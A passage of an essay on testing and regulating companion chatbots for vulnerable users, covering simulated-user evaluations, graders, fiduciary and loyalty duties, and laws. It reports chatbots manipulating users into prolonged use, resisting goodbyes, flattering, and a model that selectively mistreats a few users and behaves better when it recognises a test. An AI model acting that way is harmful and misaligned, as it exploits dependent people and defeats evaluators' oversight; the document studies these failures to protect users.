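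Evaluations also need to cover whole conversations. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply 2 percent of the time, independently of what came before, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain them, but those conversations would be worse. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should follow how people's reliance develops over a conversation and judge what happens to them, sometimes days or weeks later. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to stop taking her medicine, the most important result is whether she stopped and how she was a month later, which only a study of real people can measure.

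Another test is how a chatbot behaves when the user's interests conflict with keeping her in the conversation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, classify replies that steer people towards prolonged or repeated use as a kind of manipulation. Researchers could test for this with paired conversations. In one, a lonely user says that a friend has invited her out but she would rather watch television. In the other, she says she would rather stay and talk to the chatbot. A chatbot that encourages her to go in the first conversation but not in the second is putting its continued use ahead of her interests, whatever the reason.

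Most tests give the chatbot no history with the user, so they cannot show how it behaves once someone has come to trust it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) gives chatbots memories of earlier, harmless conversations before a harmful request, and warns that these memories can make the request look legitimate. A chatbot that has discussed a man's hunting trips for weeks might be less cautious when he asks about guns during a crisis.

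Researchers could vary trust and dependence separately, as in the four versions of the story about the carer. The simulated user would either be new to the chatbot or have confided in it for weeks, and would either have other people to turn to or have nobody. Suppose the chatbot failed new users 10 percent of the time if they had friends and 15 percent if they had none, but failed familiar users 15 percent of the time if they had friends and 35 percent if they had none. Familiarity would then add 5 percentage points to the failure rate for users with friends and 20 for isolated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) already uses a similar design, combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking closeness or wanting permission to take a risk, in conversations with nine chatbots.

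### Simulated users and automated graders

Tests with simulated users depend on how realistically a model plays the user. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), people read 100 messages from a model playing children aged 7 to 11 and judged 70 percent of the messages clearly childlike. In Mock and colleagues' study, clinicians rated GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated teenagers "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. These results are respectable, but a real teenager might also stop replying, lie about her age or return three days later in a different mood.

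Some researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases them on people's past Reddit posts and checks how closely the language matches. But people may write differently to a chatbot than to strangers on a forum. *DelusionEval* (2026) points out that none of the earlier tests of delusions it reviews used data from real users' conversations with chatbots.

Automated graders also introduce error. Zhou and colleagues found that their grader's scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with those of two people, whose scores agreed more closely with each other. Williams and colleagues found that a grading model could detect open encouragement of drug use but often missed subtler steering. This is a serious weakness because the filtered training produced that subtler kind. The grader and the chatbot may also share blind spots if the same company made both, as when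 Kempermann and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to grade GPT-5.

These errors affect some conclusions more than others. A grader that is equally strict with every chatbot can rank them correctly even if all its scores are too high. The exact failure rates are less reliable, and so are comparisons between groups of users whom the grader might judge differently.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better in a test than with real users because it responds to features that set the test apart, even without any plan to deceive. If simulated teenagers describe their symptoms more neatly than real ones do, a chatbot may respond with more care because the messages resemble examples from its safety training. Its score would then overstate how carefully it treats real teenagers, and making the test longer would not correct this.

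The model that learned to target 2 percent of users treated nearly everyone well, so a tester who didn't know which users it mistreated would probably have passed it. Williams and colleagues conclude that the best place to look for such behaviour is in replies to the kind of conversations used in training, which normally only the company that trained the model can see.

Researchers could check whether simulated tests are accurate by taking real conversations, with the users' permission, and having the model answer the same messages again alongside simulated ones on the same subjects. The people grading the replies should not know which users were real. If the model failed real users in 30 percent of conversations and simulated users in 10 percent, the simulated test would understate the failure rate, whether or not the model had recognised it as a test. Outside researchers could do this only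 if providers or users gave them the conversations, and the users whose conversations matter most may be unable to give permission.

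## Design rules and legal duties for AI systems that vulnerable people use

Tests can show that a chatbot mistreats vulnerable users, but its designers also need to know how to treat them well. The arguments about the four thefts suggest three rules. If a provider wrongs people by inviting their trust and then failing them, it should not invite trust that it will not honour. If a provider has duties to people because they depend on it, it should protect them whether or not they trust it. And if a provider can change or withdraw a system that someone depends on, it should answer to that person for how it uses that power.

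### Trust that the provider will not honour

Lange proposes a principle he calls commitment calibration. If a companion chatbot tells a user "I'll always be here for you", the provider should be willing to honour that commitment or should design the chatbot not to make it. No company can promise to exist for ever, so the chatbot should not say this.

Designers also need to consider the expectations that a system's behavior creates. A companion that remembers the name of a user's dead brother, and asks how she is coping on the anniversary of his death, leads her to expect that it will remember next year too. If the provider deletes a companion's memories when a user stops paying, it should tell her so before she starts confiding.

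Providers might answer that everyone knows a chatbot is software. Lange replies that companies design companions so that this knowledge does not govern how people use them. This reply is only partly convincing, because a user who knows that her companion is a product can work out that the company might change it. But she cannot work out that the company has already decided to change it next month, which the company knows and can easily tell her.

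Lange applies a weaker version of the principle to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. A provider that foresees people using its system as a companion, and lets them, must either design the system to discourage such use or accept the obligations that come with it.

A company could escape this principle by advertising its AI companion as greedy and manipulative, because nobody would trust the companion and so it could not betray anyone. The example of the dishonest carer who warns her client raised the same problem, because a warning does little to help someone who has no alternative.

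### Protection that rises with dependence

Goodin's argument closes the loophole by extending the provider's duty to everyone who depends on its system, including those who distrust it. Identifying who depends on it is difficult. Many providers either restrict all users equally or apply stricter rules to groups such as children and old people. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that neither approach works well.

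Restricting all users takes support away from people who benefit from it, and some of them will move to less regulated systems. It also fails to prevent much of the harm, which builds up over many conversations. A chatbot that answers "I understand, and I am here" and one that coolly lists options can make a person equally dependent if both are available without limit.

Lists of vulnerable groups also leave it unclear which rules should apply to someone who belongs to several groups. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A person who was coping may also stop coping within months, after a divorce or a diagnosis. Labels can humiliate people, and users learn which facts to hide to avoid restrictions.

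Xu and colleagues therefore propose protecting people in vulnerable situations, whichever group they belong to. A situation includes the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing, and features of the product such as constant availability. They describe five kinds of vulnerable situation, which often overlap.

| Situation | How a caring reply can do harm | What the system should do |
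|---|---|---|
| Physical: injury, illness or danger | It soothes someone who needs urgent help | In an emergency, say so plainly and explain how to get help |
| Emotional: distress beyond the person's usual ability to cope | Constant reassurance makes the person need more of it | Acknowledge the distress without adding to it |
| Cognitive: beliefs that are easy to distort | Agreement sounds like confirmation | Put accuracy before agreement |
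| Autonomy: decisions made under pressure or handed over to the system | It presents one choice as the caring one | Show the alternatives and support the person's own reasoning |
| Relational: attachment to the system | It becomes easier than people and then replaces them | Claim no special intimacy and never penalise leaving |

They still give children extra protection from the start. Thousands of ordinary conversations with an AI companion might teach a child to expect a friend who never disagrees, even though no single conversation would look dangerous.

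The proposal also says that a system should infer only as much as it needs to respond well, let the user disagree with its guesses, and prefer mild, reversible measures. It should not keep a lasting record that someone is vulnerable. This last rule is hard to reconcile with the rest, since Xu and colleagues say that growing attachment shows only across many conversations. A provider could perhaps keep the conversations, with the user's consent, and reassess the user's situation each time without storing the conclusion, but anyone who obtained the conversations could make the same judgement.

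A more serious problem, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge, is that current systems cannot reliably do all this. The chatbots in Mock and colleagues' tests mishandled about half of the indirect signs of suicide risk, so it would be unwise to make every protection depend on noticing who needs it. Everyone should have the protections that place almost no burden on other users. Nobody benefits from a chatbot that pleads with them to stay or falsely claims to have a medical licence, so a provider can forbid both without finding out who is vulnerable. Only measures that would burden people who don't need them, such as interrupting a conversation, should depend on judgements about a person's situation.

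### Notice, transition and complaints

Lange also proposes separating a provider's commercial interests from its power to change a companion. Independent reviewers would examine updates that affect established relationships, and the provider would face limits on making money from intimate disclosures. He thinks the provider should give users notice and a period to opt out before it changes a companion's personality, and should provide copies of past conversations and help with the transition if the service ends.

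The right to opt out needs an exception for urgent safety changes. When OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, some users probably preferred the flattery. Letting them keep it would have left the harmful version running for the people most attached to it. A provider should be able to make such a change at once, as long as it explains the change and an outside reviewer can check that safety was the real reason. Otherwise a company could describe any unpopular cost cut as a safety measure.

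Continuity also costs money. At the rate Character.AI was losing money before its bankruptcy, three more months of operation would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about the same as the business's reported price of $24.7 million. A failing company cannot find that much money, so a duty to wind down slowly would have to require companies to set money aside in advance. This would keep some small companies out of the market, but small companies are also the most likely to disappear.

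Notice and transition are of little use to someone whose complaint nobody reads. A user who loses two years of shared history in an update should be able to reach an employee who can explain what happened and perhaps restore the history. She should also be able to appeal to someone outside the company, because its staff have an interest in deciding that nothing went wrong.

### Whether trust would survive knowing how the product earns money

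A relationship passes Baier's test if each party's trust would survive learning what the other relies on. When a free companion chatbot shows advertisements, the company earns more the longer people talk. If the company told each new user that it trains the companion to keep her talking because it sells her time to advertisers, she would probably take it less personally the next time the companion asked her to stay a little longer.

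But a company can earn money from people's attention without failing the test. Readers know that publishers want them to keep turning pages, and they still trust a good novelist. If a company relies only on its users enjoying the conversations, telling them so changes little. It fails if it relies on guilt, or on users' belief that the companion's interest in them has nothing to do with sales. A company that charges a monthly fee can also fail, by relying on users' fear of losing a companion they no longer enjoy.

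Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, cite evidence that Facebook has depended on this kind of ignorance. Surveys suggested that over two thirds of its users did not know it collected data to classify their interests and traits, and that an overwhelming majority did not want personalised advertisements, which were the company's source of income.

A provider could apply the test as an experiment by telling a random half of its new users, in plain words, how the product earns money and what the company trains the companion to do. If those users trusted the companion much less a month later than the others did, the others' trust would depend partly on not knowing these facts. The provider would have to ask users how much they trust the companion, not just measure how much they use it, because a man with nobody else to talk to might believe the notice and keep using the companion anyway. He would be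 in much the same position as the client in case C.

### Information fiduciaries

A company has little reason to adopt these rules if they reduce its income, so lawyers have proposed requiring loyalty by law. Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, builds on the rule that doctors, lawyers and accountants may not use what clients tell them against those clients. He suggests treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties, even if their contracts don't include them.

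Courts usually require an undertaking of loyalty before they treat someone as a fiduciary. Balkin would instead let legislatures or courts create a new category of fiduciary, based on the trust a service invites and the dependence it creates. A company's size would not determine whether it belonged. Duties would also vary, so a search engine would owe its users less than a psychotherapist owes her patients.

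The proposal has an advantage in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech. A stranger who overhears a secret may have a constitutional right to repeat it, but a doctor who hears it from a patient generally does not. Balkin thinks a law could restrict information fiduciaries in the same way.

Khan and Pozen make three main objections, with Facebook as their example:

- Directors already owe duties to shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, so directors would have divided loyalties.
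- A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, but a communications network does not need to track its users. Facebook demands their data as its price.
- Clients understand and approve the basic terms of their relationship with a lawyer, while most users do not understand what Facebook does.

The comparison with doctors fits a companion chatbot better than it fits Facebook. A chatbot cannot respond to a user's grief unless she describes it, and it may present itself as a friend or therapist. Her need for protection is also more obvious. But the objections about shareholders and users' understanding apply just as strongly to companion chatbots.

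Tuch (2020) answers the objection that a company's duties to its users would conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. Most large American companies follow Delaware corporate law, which requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If the law gave a company duties to its users, directors who deliberately made the company breach those duties could be personally liable, even if the breach made money for shareholders. Tuch adds that financial companies have long owed duties to their clients, and the supposed conflict has not troubled the courts.

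Tuch is right about the legal conflict, but the commercial conflict remains. He argues that people need fiduciary protection most when the other party has strong reasons to be selfish. Solicitors, for example, could gain a great deal by robbing their clients. But they can also make a good living honestly, whereas some companies might lose most of their income if they stopped exploiting their users' attachment. Tuch leaves open whether such businesses would have to change, and says the change might be desirable. If an AI companion can make money only by exploiting lonely people, the product is objectionable, and its lost income is not a good argument against the duty.

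Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, also worry that the proposal would make people complacent about the power of large platforms. They have a point, because a company could call itself a fiduciary and change very little. But a duty of loyalty does not prevent a legislature from also breaking up a monopoly or banning a kind of advertising.

### The duty of loyalty

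Richards and Hartzog (2021), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, propose a more specific duty. A company would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to it, but only to the extent of that exposure. It could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. Courts could presume that certain practices are disloyal and leave the company to prove otherwise.

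A legal presumption against the provider would help users whose AI companions resist goodbyes. If a companion answers a user's goodbye by describing itself taking hold of her arm, she can hardly prove why it did so, but the provider has the records of how it trained and tested the companion. Under the proposal, the provider could have to show that the reply served her interests. Courts already do something similar when they presume undue influence.

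Richards and Hartzog base the duty on the opportunism that becomes possible when people trust companies with their information. Because the duty depends on this exposure, it could also cover a user who distrusts the company but confides in its chatbot anyway. The duty also stays manageable because it covers only this exposure. A company that knows about a man's debts must not use that knowledge to sell him an expensive loan, but it does not have to pay off the debts.

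Critics say that "best interests" is too vague. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, would add specific rules in five areas: collecting data, personalising services, controlling others' access to users, influencing users, and managing how users interact with each other. The rules on influence would matter most for AI companions.

A duty of loyalty does not cover every failure, however. If a chatbot misses a sign of suicide risk because its maker tested it badly, the maker has been careless but may not have put its own interests first. Vulnerable users therefore also need a duty of care, which most of the families' lawsuits already rely on.

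Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that directors of Delaware companies already have a duty to look after the data their businesses depend on, including by preparing for foreseeable changes in the law. But they owe this duty to the company. If the company sold its users' secrets and lost money as a result, shareholders might have a claim against the directors, but the duty would give the users no remedy.

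### What current rules require

Developers have also written their own rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was replacing a simple list of rules for its Claude models with a longer "constitution". *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to support people who rely on it emotionally while helping them find other support. It also asks Claude to consider whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, which is close to Baier's test. According to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the constitution forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know.

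OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section telling its models to respect users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. That December it added principles for users under 18.

These documents cover more of a conversation than any law does, but users cannot enforce them. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* concedes that Claude might not always live up to the document. The documents also mostly govern what a model says, so a provider can withdraw a model without notice even if the model has followed its constitution fully.

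| Rule | Date | Main protection | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applied from 2 February 2025 | Bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities and causes significant harm | National authorities, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| New York's companion law | In force from 5 November 2025 | Steps to detect and respond to suicide risk; reminders that the companion is not human | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
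| California's SB 243 | In force from 1 January 2026 | Steps to prevent suicidal content; extra protection for known minors | Injured users, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force from 15 July 2026 | Limits on human-like services, including measures against dependence | Government regulators |

Article 5 comes closest to Wood's account of exploitation. It covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators do not have to prove that the provider intended this. But it is unclear whether loneliness alone counts as a social situation, and a system's single plea to a user to stay for ten more minutes would hardly count as significant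 harm. A regulator would probably need evidence of how months of such pleas affected someone.

The American laws are narrower and easier to apply. New York requires AI companions to remind every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California requires a similar reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Both states require companies to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must also report each year on how they handle such cases.

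The reminders are accurate, but few adult users need them, since someone who has talked to a companion for a year usually knows it is not human. She may not know that the company can change the companion's personality next week, read her messages, or sell them with the business. A yearly notice of those facts might help her more than repeated reminders that she is talking to software. Amugongo and colleagues make a related criticism of compliance in general, that an explanation can satisfy a regulator and still mean nothing to the people it concerns.

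Draft rules published by China's regulator in December 2025 went further than either state's law. They would bar companies from designing services to replace human contact or encourage addiction, and from obstructing users who want to leave. Companies would have to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and advance notice before taking a service offline. If a user explicitly proposed suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

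The New York and California laws do not cover notice or transition when a companion changes. Neither would have required Luka to warn Replika's users in 2023, or OpenAI to keep its promise of plenty of notice about GPT-4o. This is a serious gap because the power to change a companion is the clearest difference between a provider and an ordinary friend or therapist.

The best-known penalties and lawsuits so far rely mostly on older law. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million in 2025 because, among other failings, the app lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and an effective way to keep children out. Penalties under newer laws may be too small to change a large company's behaviour. New York's law allows fines of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations.

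### A user who asks the system to tell nobody

Suppose a man of 30 has talked to the same companion chatbot most nights for a year. One night he writes that he has been thinking about killing himself. He says he has no plan to do it tonight, and he asks the chatbot to promise not to tell anyone. He is afraid his wife would take the children and his employer would find out.

A system designed only to keep him talking would promise that nobody would ever know. But the provider's software may flag the message, staff may read it, and a court may order the provider to hand it over, so the promise would invite trust that the provider might not honour. Balkin suggests that the government should need a warrant, or at least a good reason, to obtain such information from an information fiduciary. This would reduce the risk, but the chatbot still could not truthfully make the promise.

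Refusing to discuss the subject would be worse. The company has spent a year encouraging the man to confide, and he has finally written what matters most. If the chatbot replies with a telephone number and closes the conversation, he may conclude that even a machine does not want to hear it. Xu and colleagues warn that withdrawing recognition can itself harm someone in distress. The refusal is more serious because he depends on the chatbot and may have nobody else he is willing to tell.

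The provider could instead contact his wife or the police. That might save his life, but it might also bring about what he fears, and the provider could easily be wrong about the danger. In the earlier example, more than two thirds of the system's flags for suicidal conversations were mistakes. A provider that called somebody after every flag would send police or frightened relatives to many people who had never discussed a suicidal plan.

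Automatic calls would also discourage people from confiding. Suppose 1,000 people would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if it kept them private, and the conversation would lead 300 of them to seek help. Now suppose the chatbot alerts a relative every time, so only 500 people confide, and half of them, 250, get help. Fewer people get help than before, but the provider's records would show the success rate rising from 30 to 50 percent, because they would omit the people who stopped confiding. These numbers are invented, and a real policy might do better, but a provider should find out how many people stop confiding before it claims success.

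OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not reporting users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. The next month it said it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Age is a reasonable ground for treating these users differently, but some children are afraid of a parent. Freyd's work on abuse within families is a reason to ask a teenager which adult would be safe to call.

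The best reply to the man in this example would decline to make the promise but continue the conversation. It would tell him truthfully who might see what he wrote, and that the system will not pass it to his wife or employer. It would ask directly whether he is in danger now and whether he has the means to harm himself within reach. It would also give him a crisis line and offer to help him work out what to say to one person he trusts. Xu and colleagues put physical safety above every other aim in an emergency, because a soothing conversation can delay someone who needs to act. They also want systems to treat a user's account of his situation as evidence, so the chatbot should take seriously his statement that he has no plan for tonight but still ask about the danger.

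If he later wrote that he was about to act, the system should tell him plainly to call emergency services, and the provider would have good reason to alert somebody if it could. Therapists break confidences in similar circumstances, but a good therapist explains this at the first session, before the patient has told her anything. A provider should do the same, because if it explains the limits only after he has confided, he has reason to say that it tricked him.

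Much of the conflict between privacy and protection would disappear if the provider had asked him months earlier, when he was well, whom to contact in an emergency. He might have named his sister. He could change his mind whenever he was not in crisis, but the provider would have to tell him at the start whether he could also cancel during one. Calling her would then carry out his own decision, even if he begged the system not to that night. Some people would name nobody, and the provider would still have to choose between contacting a stranger at an emergency service and telling no one. When death seems imminent, it should contact the emergency service and accept that it will sometimes be wrong and that some of the people it tried to help will never confide in it again.
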